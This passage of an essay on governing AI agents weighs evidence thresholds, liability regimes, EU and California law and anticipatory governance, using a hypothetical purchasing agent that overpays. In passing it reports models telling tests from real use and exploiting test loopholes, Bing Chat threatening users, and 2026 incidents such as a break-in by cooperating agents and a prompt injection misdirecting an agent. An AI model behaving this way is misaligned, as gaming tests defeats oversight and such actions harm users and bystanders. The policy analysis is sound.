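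The repair in this example costs 25 and saves only 20, so someone who cared only about this episode would skip it. Waiting would then cost 100*p*, and the threshold would rise slightly, to 20%. A vendor would probably make the repair anyway to stop the fault from recurring.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost of acting early | Cost of waiting | Early action is cheaper when *p* exceeds |
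|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 + 50*p* | 105*p* | 18% |
| People find the harm quickly and lose only 30 | 10 + 50*p* | 55*p* | never |
| The repair costs 5 instead of 25 | 10 + 50*p* | 85*p* | 29% |
| The safeguards cost 40 | 40 + 50*p* | 105*p* | 73% |
| Nobody can withdraw the rule, which costs another 30 if the harm never occurs | 40 + 20*p* | 105*p* | 47% |
| The safeguards target the wrong risk and prevent only a tenth of the harm | 10 + 90*p* | 105*p* | 67% |

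The argument for these safeguards depends heavily on harms staying hidden, because if people would find the harm quickly, waiting costs less however likely the harm is. A costly rule needs much stronger evidence. A licensing system that keeps most vendors out of the market might cost 40 or more, which would make sense only if the harm were likely. An irreversible rule is also harder to justify than a reversible one with the same initial cost, because its costs continue even if the fear turns out to be wrong.

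Narayanan and Kapoor object to this whole method. They argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, and that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. The objection is strong for catastrophes that have never happened but weaker for overpayments, which a vendor can count in a random sample of accounts. Officials also don't need an exact estimate to apply the threshold, only to know whether *p* is above or below 18%. But if one official believes the probability is 2% and another believes it is 40%, they can't use the calculation to determine who is right.

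### How much evidence should a rule require?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the choice facing governments an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it warns that pre-release tests have become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A government that waits for test results may therefore still not learn about a dangerous ability before release.

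*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before any regulation makes that evidence harder to obtain. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, the web assistant sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Researchers also tend to study effects that are easy to measure in a laboratory, and many work for AI companies or have received money from them. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because an opponent can use the documents in court, so a company with no duty to keep records may be safer not knowing about the dangers.

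Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. The comparison is only partly fair. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the tobacco industry was disputing it. There is still little evidence about how often agents harm their users in everyday work, so people can ask for more in good faith. Casper and colleagues caution against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as a single camp.

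Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced systems with the government, reporting serious incidents, documenting how to shut a system down, and protecting whistleblowers.

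The worked example can include such a rule. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a duty to keep logs and report incidents costs 2. It prevents nothing directly, but people find the harm sooner and lose 40 instead of 80. Including the repair, the expected cost is 2 + 65*p*. This is cheaper than waiting once *p* exceeds 5% and cheaper than the full safeguards until *p* reaches about 53%, so the duty is the best of the three options over a wide range of probabilities.

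That result depends on the logging duty being cheap and on somebody reading the logs. Casper and colleagues answer the objection about cost by noting that major developers have already promised to do much of this work. That answer works well for OpenAI or Google, but less well for a bookkeeping vendor with ten employees. They also respond to the fear that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation later. They argue that if this happens, it will be because policymakers found the reports persuasive, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

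One article that Casper and colleagues criticized was a 2024 piece by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, which argued that highly committal policies should require strong evidence of risk. They objected that it had not disclosed five authors' ties to AI businesses. In 2025 the same seventeen, with three more researchers, published a fuller proposal that did list industry ties. It recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers from legal action. It also suggested agreeing in advance on which evidence should trigger which response, so that people who disagree about whether the evidence will ever appear can still plan together. Both groups therefore support rules that produce evidence, and their remaining disagreement is mostly about rules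 that restrict products.

Narayanan was one of the seventeen. His essay with Kapoor also recommends policies for gathering evidence, and it treats transparency as helpful however AI develops.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, recommends collecting evidence about agents before writing prescriptive rules. Its paper *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* favours testbeds and sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision, and lists 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones for researchers to answer. Partnership on AI considers this a good time to prepare because problems with reliability and security have held back the adoption of agents.

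How much a sandbox reveals depends on its size. Suppose agents have the fault described earlier, which makes them overpay by $40 for 0.2% of users each week. Over twelve weeks, a sandbox with 20 firms has about a 38% chance of containing at least one such payment, and one with 200 firms has about a 99% chance. Someone would still have to check every payment to find it. Neither sandbox would show what happens when thousands of agents react to the same shortage of varnish. Some evidence can come only from monitoring ordinary use, which is a reason to require such monitoring early.

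Shamir (2024), in *AI Agents*, proposed a similar sequence before agents were in wide use. He argued that governments should first make sure they can see what agents do and trace who is responsible, and only then design specific restrictions or liability rules. He thought existing rules for language models would not be enough, because a chatbot can only give harmful instructions but an agent may carry them out.

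The incidents of 2026 show that problems can go undiscovered until someone looks for them. According to Matias and Zhang, after OpenAI's disclosure in the summer, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had not been discovered or disclosed before. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting that covers agents and openly available models as well as the most advanced models from the largest companies.

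A former head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wants governments to act on even less evidence. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), they propose a weekly council of AI companies and security officials. It would assess incidents and near misses, consider the most dangerous plausible explanation, and report to one senior White House official with the power to order tests or an emergency response. The council would need no new agency or law, so it seems to meet the third premise. The article supports the idea with disasters that followed ignored warnings, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Fukushima meltdown. Perrow's work on accidents suggests that such a list leaves out similar warnings that no disaster followed. Weekly meetings would be little burden, but emergency measures based on false alarms would be disruptive.

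### The case for waiting

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer made a general argument for waiting in his book *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014. He argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. In his view, society can deal with most problems as they appear, and policies designed around the worst outcomes prevent the best ones from happening.

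This objection challenges the third premise, because a rule that seems to impose little burden may prevent large benefits. Those losses are also hidden. A workshop might eventually notice that its agent overpays, but it has no bill to check and nobody to complain to if a rule kept the agent off the market.

Delaying a useful product could cost its users a lot. Suppose purchasing agents would save each of 50,000 firms $500 a year. A rule that delays the product by a year would cost those firms $25 million. The hypothetical overpayment fault costs users $4,000 a week, so it would take about 120 years to cost as much. Even a week's delay would cost about $480,000, ten times the loss from the fault over twelve weeks.

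The calculation is a strong argument against making vendors wait for permission to sell. It is a much weaker argument against duties that apply while they sell, such as keeping logs or comparing payments with quotes. It is also based on a small fault, and an agent with access to 50,000 bank accounts could do far more damage. The people at risk also do not always benefit. The moderator of the German wiki, for example, gained nothing from the tests that filled his site with messages.

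Rules can also help a technology spread. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones, whose legal status in the United States was unclear until the aviation regulator set rules in 2016. The number of registered drones, certified pilots and commercial uses then grew rapidly. A small firm might likewise be more willing to let an agent pay its suppliers if it knew what records the agent's vendor had to keep.

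#### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is more time than the second premise suggests. A new ability has little economic effect until companies have built products around it and their customers have reorganised their work, which takes much longer than improving a model. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expects the transformation to take decades. He and Kapoor also argue that organisations test new systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, so dangerous systems fail before they reach the important ones. If they are right, regulators can watch adoption and act before it is too late.

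Agents are spreading. Matias and Zhang report that hundreds of thousands of agent tools had been deployed and downloaded by early 2026, many of them for finance and business operations, and that Muse, a system for agents that Meta released in September, quickly passed four million users. But these figures don't measure how many firms could no longer manage without an agent, and dependence is what makes control difficult. The second premise may therefore not be true of agents yet, though it may become true.

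The argument about gradual trust has a larger gap, because it only works if people notice when a system fails its early trials. An agent that overpays by $40 for a few users would pass most trials and be trusted with larger purchases. Chan and colleagues concluded in 2023 that hype and heavy investment would probably outweigh any effect of failures in slowing the adoption of agentic systems.

Slow adoption doesn't restrain attackers. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, concedes that an attacker can cause harm without any organisation adopting the technology. The essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but argues that AI's risks are unlike those of earlier technologies because new abilities can surprise even the developers. Thompson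 thinks this could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

#### Resilience instead of prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, or preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. They adopt legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens's scheme of four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which apply before harm occurs, and liability and resilience, which apply afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI badly because its risks are hard to identify before release.

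The two positions are closer than these labels make them seem. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience requires action before harm occurs. The policies they think would help in any future include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful events, and protection for whistleblowers and researchers. These are close to the process rules that Casper and colleagues want. A later AI as Normal Technology post adds that the original essay should have made clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse risks, which would include many small overpayments.

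The main disagreement is over restrictions on who may build or distribute powerful AI, such as licences and bans on publishing models' weights. Narayanan and Kapoor think such policies are impractical to enforce and would concentrate the technology in a few companies. When many products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit them all, much as worms spread through computers running Windows in the 2000s. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Such restrictions are usually burdensome and hard to reverse, so the argument for early governance does not support them without much stronger evidence. But publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, which makes this dispute harder to settle than the one over logs.

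#### Advantages for large companies

Early rules may also protect large companies from competition. Suppose a yearly audit costs any vendor $200,000. A vendor with 50,000 customers pays $4 per customer, while a start-up with 500 customers pays $400 per customer and may give up. Large companies also have more staff to advise the officials who write the rules, and can steer the rules towards what those companies already do. This is another objection to the third premise, because a measure that is cheap for established companies may still harm the public greatly by reducing competition.

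Regulators can reduce this problem by basing duties on the number of users or the amount of money an agent handles. Casper and colleagues defend similar thresholds for advanced models, based on development cost or computing power. They admit that these are poor measures of risk, but argue that the worst result of a badly drawn registration threshold is some unnecessary paperwork. However, if the ten small vendors in the earlier overpayment example were all exempt from reporting, nobody would combine the few complaints each received. A short standard form might be inexpensive enough for every vendor to complete, with full audits required only of the largest.

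#### Rules aimed at the wrong risk

The argument's unstated assumption that early measures do some good may be its weakest part. Narayanan and Kapoor give several examples of how rules can entrench the wrong categories. A law that treats all of hiring as high-risk covers both software that rejects applicants and software that only reads scanned forms. A law that distinguishes only between fully automated decisions and all others gives companies no reason to develop intermediate forms of oversight, such as the workshop's €500 approval limit. If the law treated the agent as fully automated with or without the limit, the vendor would gain nothing legally by offering it.

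A few years ago, requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes would have seemed an obvious safeguard. Yan's experiment suggests that this safeguard works badly, but an early law could have required vendors to keep it.

Duties to keep records and report incidents are less vulnerable to this objection, because they don't require lawmakers to guess which failure will occur. Lawmakers still have to guess which records will matter. A log of only the workshop's payments, for instance, would have left out the e-mail about the supplier's new bank details. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of guessing wrong by letting a regulator update the list of required records, and by letting a duty lapse at the end of its term if it has produced nothing useful.

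### Views that changed after the incidents of 2026

Two of the leading sceptics, Kapoor and Narayanan, write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026) that their views have changed. They now support liability for developers and standards for how AI companies are run. They seek a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, which has largely seen the incidents as a crisis of alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend.

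In 2025 they thought regulators were right to concentrate on how people use AI rather than on how companies develop it, with exceptions such as transparency. The incidents are a good reason to give developers more attention, because most of the well-documented ones happened during tests, before any customer was involved, and rules about customers' use would not have prevented them. They are a much weaker reason to abandon the prediction of slow adoption, because we can't learn from a break-in during a test how quickly businesses such as furniture workshops will come to depend on AI purchasing agents.

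## Would liability after harm be enough?

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, even without rules that specify how. A serious objection to early rules is that lawmakers may choose the wrong safeguards. Relying on liability would also avoid this problem, because each company would choose its own safeguards and pay for the harm if it chose badly.

### How the prospect of paying prevents harm

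Suppose the bookkeeping vendor's purchasing agent has a 5% chance each year of causing an outsider a $1 million loss. The vendor, which is the deployer, could add a check that costs $20,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%. The check would prevent an average of $40,000 in losses a year (4% of $1 million), twice its cost. If the vendor had to pay for every such loss, it would save that $40,000 itself, so it would add the check even if no regulator required it.

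*Liability for Accidents* (2008), an encyclopedia article by the economist Steven Shavell, gives the general version of this argument. If a company spends *x* on care, an accident costing *h* happens with probability *p*(*x*), and society's expected cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Strict liability makes the company pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Its expected cost then equals society's, so its cheapest choice is also the best one for society. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. If the court sets that standard correctly, the company will meet it to avoid paying. But the court has to work out how much care was reasonable and how much the company took, which it doesn't need to do under strict liability.

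Negligence is the more common rule, and the law mostly reserves strict liability for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. One weakness of negligence is that a careful company pays nothing for the harm that remains. In the example, that harm is $10,000 a year, which the vendor can ignore when deciding how widely to sell the agent.

### Four considerations

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared liability with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risks, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might never face a claim, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that the existing practice of leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulating major health and environmental hazards directly broadly made sense.

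The vendor knows its agent better than a regulator does and can change a safeguard as soon as it learns of a better one, which mostly favours liability. But a company can't guard against a fault it doesn't know about. Knight Capital itself bore the loss from its runaway program, so it had as strong a financial incentive as liability could provide, and it still didn't find the old code. This is only one case, though, and it doesn't show how many other firms avoided failures because of the same incentive.

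A vendor can't pay more in damages than it has. A large AI developer could easily pay $1 million, but a vendor with ten employees might have only $400,000. The check would then save the smaller vendor $16,000 a year (4% of $400,000), which is less than the check costs. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how it behaves.

A vendor may also escape claims altogether. If victims trace and claim for only 30% of losses, the check saves the vendor $12,000, so again the vendor won't pay for it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan compare these two problems in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. In both, companies expect to pay for less than the full harm, so they may take too few precautions.

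The table shows how much the $20,000 check would save the vendor each year under each rule. The negligence column assumes that a court would require the check and could tell whether the vendor had it.

| Situation | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Victims claim for every loss and the vendor can pay | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Victims claim for 30% of losses | $12,000 | $15,000 |
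| The vendor can pay only $400,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| Both problems together | $4,800 | $6,000 |

The check saves the vendor more under negligence because a vendor that has it owes nothing even when a loss occurs. In the third row, that saving just covers the cost of the check. Under strict liability, the check pays for itself only if victims claim for more than half of the losses or the vendor has more than $500,000.

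The incidents of 2026 suggest that claims against agents will often fail at this stage. The moderator of the German wiki thought the agents' messages were spam, and even if he had known their source, compensation for a few weeks of lost evenings would hardly have covered a lawyer's fees. Shavell points out that victims won't sue when a suit costs more than the harm, even where the threat of a suit would have prevented the harm cheaply. The $40 overpayments described earlier are an extreme case, because most victims would not know about them.

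When harm is rare, liability costs less to run than rules do, because nobody pays for a lawsuit until something goes wrong, while every vendor has to pay to comply with a rule. When victims do sue, however, legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for each dollar they receive, according to estimates that Shavell cites.

### Who would pay for a harmful order?

Suppose the purchasing agent replaces the workshop's usual water-based varnish with a cheaper, highly flammable one, and nobody notices. The vapour ignites, and the fire destroys the belongings of a tenant upstairs, who has never heard of the agent.

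The tenant would probably sue the workshop, the user, for storing a flammable liquid carelessly. The workshop could blame the vendor for letting the agent change products without asking. The vendor could blame the developer's model, or the provider of a catalogue search tool that left out the hazard warning. Reed and colleagues argue that making one party carry all the regulatory duties would make it liable for things it could neither know nor control. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible, but also hold the other companies responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That is fairer to the companies, but the tenant might have to pursue four defendants. The law can reduce this problem by letting the tenant recover full damages from any one of the liable companies, which then divide the bill among themselves.

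A mistaken order can also harm the supplier. If the agent orders 400 litres of specially mixed varnish that nobody wanted, the supplier will want payment. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law under which the user of an automated contracting system is responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Singapore's highest court reached a similar result in 2020, when it upheld cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had known about the mistake, the court considered what that side's programmer had known. This test would be harder to apply to a purchasing agent, because nobody programs its individual choices.

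In another case, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. These cases are useful guides, but neither involved software that could choose a supplier and pay it.

California has since ruled out a defence like Air Canada's by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, these defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's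 *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's labour federation among the bill's supporters, and the technology lobby TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

In California, therefore, the workshop, vendor and developer could not all avoid paying by blaming the software, but they could still blame one another. The tenant would also generally have to show that the harm was foreseeable. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are not foreseeable unless people can understand how the system works. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable also depends largely on how specifically the court describes it. Hardly anyone could have predicted this particular change of varnish, but a vendor could easily foresee that a purchasing agent told to save money might sometimes buy an unsuitable product.

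### The EU's new product liability rules

In the European Union, the tenant may be able to sue without proving carelessness. The revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products and covers software, including software used over the internet. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The vendor could therefore be liable for the agent, and the developer for a defective model inside it. Liability for the catalogue tool is less certain, because information is not a product under the directive. The workshop only used the agent, so the tenant would have to sue the workshop under national negligence law.

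The directive also accounts for software changing after sale. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises while the product is still under its control, for example through an update. It can't reduce its liability by blaming a hacker who exploited a weakness. This could help when a prompt injection on a web page misdirects an agent, if the court considers the agent's vulnerability a defect.

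But only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, mainly injury, property damage and the loss of data they don't use professionally. The new rules therefore cover the tenant's belongings, but not a supplier's loss on a cancelled order or the workshop's overpayments, which are the hardest harm to notice. The workshop would have to rely on national law and its contract with the vendor, which may limit what the vendor owes.

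Countries may also let manufacturers escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that have kept this defence or plan to, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft law leaves it out. The defence matters for agents because some of their faults may appear only when the agents are combined with other systems.

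The rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but each country must first write them into its own law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and the other five had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the government said it would meet the deadline. A tenant in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the older law.

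The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring AI liability rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Italy has introduced its own rules. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to claim directly from the defendant's liability insurer.

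### Whose records would prove the claim?

Under the EU directive, the tenant must prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The tenant can show the damage with the burned belongings, but the vendor has the record of what the agent searched for and ordered, and the developer has its test results for the model.

Courts will be able to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that a German court will presume the product defective if the defendant disobeys such an order. Germany also allows orders against companies that the claimant isn't suing, so a developer might have to disclose evidence that helps the tenant prove a claim against the vendor. But those companies can withhold trade secrets, and the court will not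 presume a defect if they refuse to comply.

The directive also lets courts presume a defect after an obvious malfunction. If proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions.

All of this helps only a claimant who already suspects the agent. A fire investigator might identify the varnish without learning that software had chosen it. And although a court can order the vendor to organise information it has, the court can't recover a log that the vendor deleted after 30 days or never kept.

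### Could changes to liability fix these problems?

Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but the table shows that it does little about untraced losses or vendors that can't pay. Extending it to agents would also depart from the American practice of reserving it largely for uncommon, dangerous activities, since purchasing agents will be very common if they succeed. Shavell (2018) opposes that limit in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, because an activity can be common and still cause harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent.

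Compulsory insurance deals with the vendor's inability to pay. Shavell (2005) analysed it alongside minimum asset requirements, which would keep the ten-employee vendor off the market even if its agent were safe. In the example, an insurer covering the full $1 million would charge about $50,000 a year without the check and $10,000 with it, ignoring its own costs and profit. The vendor would then buy the check. But if the insurer can't tell whether the vendor uses the check, it has to charge the same either way, and the vendor has no reason to buy the check. Insurers usually respond by covering only part of the loss, so that the customer bears the rest, but a law requiring full cover would prevent this.

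Insurers also need past claims to set prices, and hidden losses produce few claims. Agents built on the same model could all fail together, so an insurer might face thousands of claims at once. Some insurers are already wary of AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

Reversing the burden of proof would require the vendor to show that its agent did not cause the harm. Suppose victims notice 60% of losses but can prove only half of those, which gives the 30% in the example. If reversing the burden let them recover every loss they noticed, the check would save the vendor $24,000 and be worth buying. If they noticed only 40%, it could save at most $16,000, however easy the claims were to prove. The vendor would also sometimes pay for losses it did not cause, which could make a useful product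 unprofitable.

Courts could instead raise damages to make up for the losses that victims never claim. Shavell shows that if a company pays for only a share *q* of the harm it causes, multiplying damages by 1/*q* restores the full incentive. If victims claim 30% of losses, the vendor would owe about $3.3 million for each $1 million loss. A vendor with $400,000 couldn't pay that, so the higher damages would not affect its decision.

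In theory, the same formula works for overpayments. If one victim in 200 makes a successful claim, each successful claimant would receive $8,000 for a $40 loss. Six such claims would cost the vendors $48,000, the total lost by all 1,200 victims in the earlier example. But a court could set the award at $8,000 only if it knew how many victims had noticed nothing, and somebody would have to check a sample of payments to find out. Larger awards would also give vendors more reason to hide mistakes.

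### When liability can work alone

Liability probably works without special rules for agents when the damage is obvious and large enough to justify a claim, and the victim can identify a company able to pay. A business is often in this position when an agent deletes its database. The tenant would also need the vendor's logs, so a duty to keep them would have to apply before the fire.

Logs alone won't catch overpayments, because nobody will ask for the records of a payment that looks normal. Somebody has to compare payments with quotes routinely, and the threat of damages gives the vendor little reason to do so while its customers don't know they are losing money. If a fault could cost thousands of firms more in total than the vendor and its insurer could pay, the agent needs spending limits before it starts work.

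## What is anticipatory governance, and how would it work for agents?

Supporters of anticipatory governance want governments, companies and the public to think through several ways a technology might develop, watch for signs of each, and agree on responses in advance. This is meant to prepare them for decisions such as how much an agent may spend, which somebody has to make before anyone knows how the agent will fail.

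### From nanotechnology to AI

Anticipatory governance took shape in the United States in the 2000s, when the government was spending heavily on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, but there were few products yet. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (Guston, 2014) describes it as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage new technologies while that is still possible. It has three parts. Foresight means imagining several plausible futures without assuming that any one of them will happen. Engagement means discussing them with the public as well as with experts. Integration brings social scientists and ethicists into laboratories, so that researchers think about the effects of their work while they can still change it.

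A bookkeeping vendor could do the same for its purchasing agent. It would imagine how agents might change how small firms buy, ask suppliers and accountants what worries them, and raise those worries with the engineers designing the payment feature.

Guston answers critics who said that nanotechnology was too vague to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that scholars working closely with scientists would come to share the scientists' overconfidence. Vagueness is less of a problem for AI agents, which people already use, but closeness is more of one because outside evaluators depend on AI developers for access, as METR's investigators did after the attack on Hugging Face.

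In Britain, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten (2013) developed a similar approach in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation*. They asked researchers to anticipate effects, question their own assumptions, include outsiders, and respond to what they learned. They had tried this on a project studying whether spraying particles into the stratosphere could cool the climate. The engineers wanted to test the equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground. Before releasing the money, the research council asked an independent panel to review the plan against five criteria. The panel judged the test safe and legal, but wanted the team to do more to explain the project, consider its later uses and consult the public. The council postponed the test in 2011. The team cancelled it the next year, partly because of concerns about a patent application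 by people connected with the project.

The balloon would have passed an ordinary safety inspection. The review revealed a lack of public discussion, but it also delayed a test that the panel itself considered safe.

The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) turned these academic ideas into advice for governments, organised into five elements. Guiding values are the principles a technology should serve, such as safety and human rights. Strategic intelligence is usable knowledge about where the technology may be heading. Stakeholder engagement involves the people a technology affects early enough for them to influence it. Agile regulation combines rules that officials regularly test and revise with non-binding standards and codes of conduct. The fifth element is international cooperation, because technologies cross borders more easily than laws do.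 *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies*, also from the OECD, applies all five elements to AI and recommends tracking incidents to spot patterns of risk early.

The advice is hard to disagree with, partly because it is so general. Two governments could both follow it and write very different rules for a purchasing agent. Most of the disagreement is about which signs to watch for and what to do when they appear.

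### Preparing without predicting

Anticipatory governance can't depend on accurate forecasts of technology, because they are often wrong. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, and it considered about 80% of the forecasts on computing and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Forecasters also miss some developments altogether. The OECD acknowledges that the release of generative AI, which produces text and images, surprised many people.

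People can prepare for an event without forecasting it. Firefighters rehearse for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear power plant, although none of them expects it on a particular day. The example comes from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who is also a sharp critic of attempts to anticipate technology.

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objects to a pattern of reasoning in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. People start with "if this ever became possible" and end with a consequence that demands attention now, as though the "if" had already come true. For example, if scientists could ever stop ageing, withholding the treatment might be comparable to murder. Some enthusiasts conclude that anyone who questions the research today already shares responsibility for deaths from ageing. Nordmann argues that this reasoning relies on credulity and diverts scarce ethical attention from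 present problems to remote possibilities.

One of Nordmann's examples was the claim that more independent machines would require new criminal codes to hold the machines responsible. Legislators have since faced a version of this question in civil law, and California responded by barring companies from blaming the software. A topic that looked speculative in 2007 was thus addressed in law by 2026. This doesn't refute Nordmann, because California acted once the products existed, and waiting for actual problems is one of the strategies he describes favourably.

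Nordmann's *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, a later discussion paper, distinguishes accidents that can happen in the world as we know it from the workings of a world that new technology has transformed. We can prepare for the accidents because similar ones have happened before, but he argues that we can't judge the transformed world, partly because its people will have different values from ours. He adds that looking too far ahead can make us miss what is nearby. Policymakers who expected the latest science to determine the future of energy were surprised by fracking, which was an old idea.

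Forged invoices and overpayments belong to the world as we know it, since human buyers have always had to deal with them. An economy in which agents do nearly all the buying and selling is closer to Nordmann's transformed world, and detailed rules for it would be guesswork. But the boundary between the two worlds moves quickly for agents. In July 2026, about 700 cooperating agents carried out a break-in that would have sounded like science fiction in 2023. Guston has replied to Nordmann that ignoring the future to concentrate on the present may help to perpetuate present injustices.

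Anticipatory governance also differs from the precautionary principle. Under the best-known version of that principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. These principles guide a government's decision today, whereas anticipatory governance is mostly meant to help it make a better decision later. Strong precaution would require the vendor to prove the agent's payment feature safe before selling it, but an anticipatory approach could let the vendor sell it to a limited number of firms while somebody measured what went wrong.

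### The working methods

Scenarios describe different possible futures, and their main use is to find measures that help in more than one. In one scenario, purchasing agents remain unreliable and most firms keep a human buyer. In another, agents become so cheap that small firms forget how to order without them. A log of the agent's payments is useful in both cases, while a telephone order line matters mainly in the second. The agent's vendor could therefore build the log now and wait to decide on the telephone line until it knows more.

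Governments would use horizon scanning, a regular search for early signs of change, to learn which scenario was coming true. The OECD recommends next diagnosing how worrying a technology is and whether governments can usefully intervene yet, and then having experts and the public assess it more fully.

Regulatory sandboxes, the supervised trials described earlier, provide evidence from a small number of real users. Their benefits to companies are easier to demonstrate than their benefits to the public. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that British financial start-ups raised about 15% more capital after entering one. This result measures investors' confidence, not how many harms the regulator discovered.

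Staged permission expands an agent's use from a trial one step at a time. The agent might start with 20 firms and payments of up to €100, move to 1,000 firms and €500, and then become available to everyone. Each step depends on the results of the last, but a step with no serious failures is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If none of *n* firms has a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 firms that is 0.3%, which would mean 150 serious failures among 50,000 firms.

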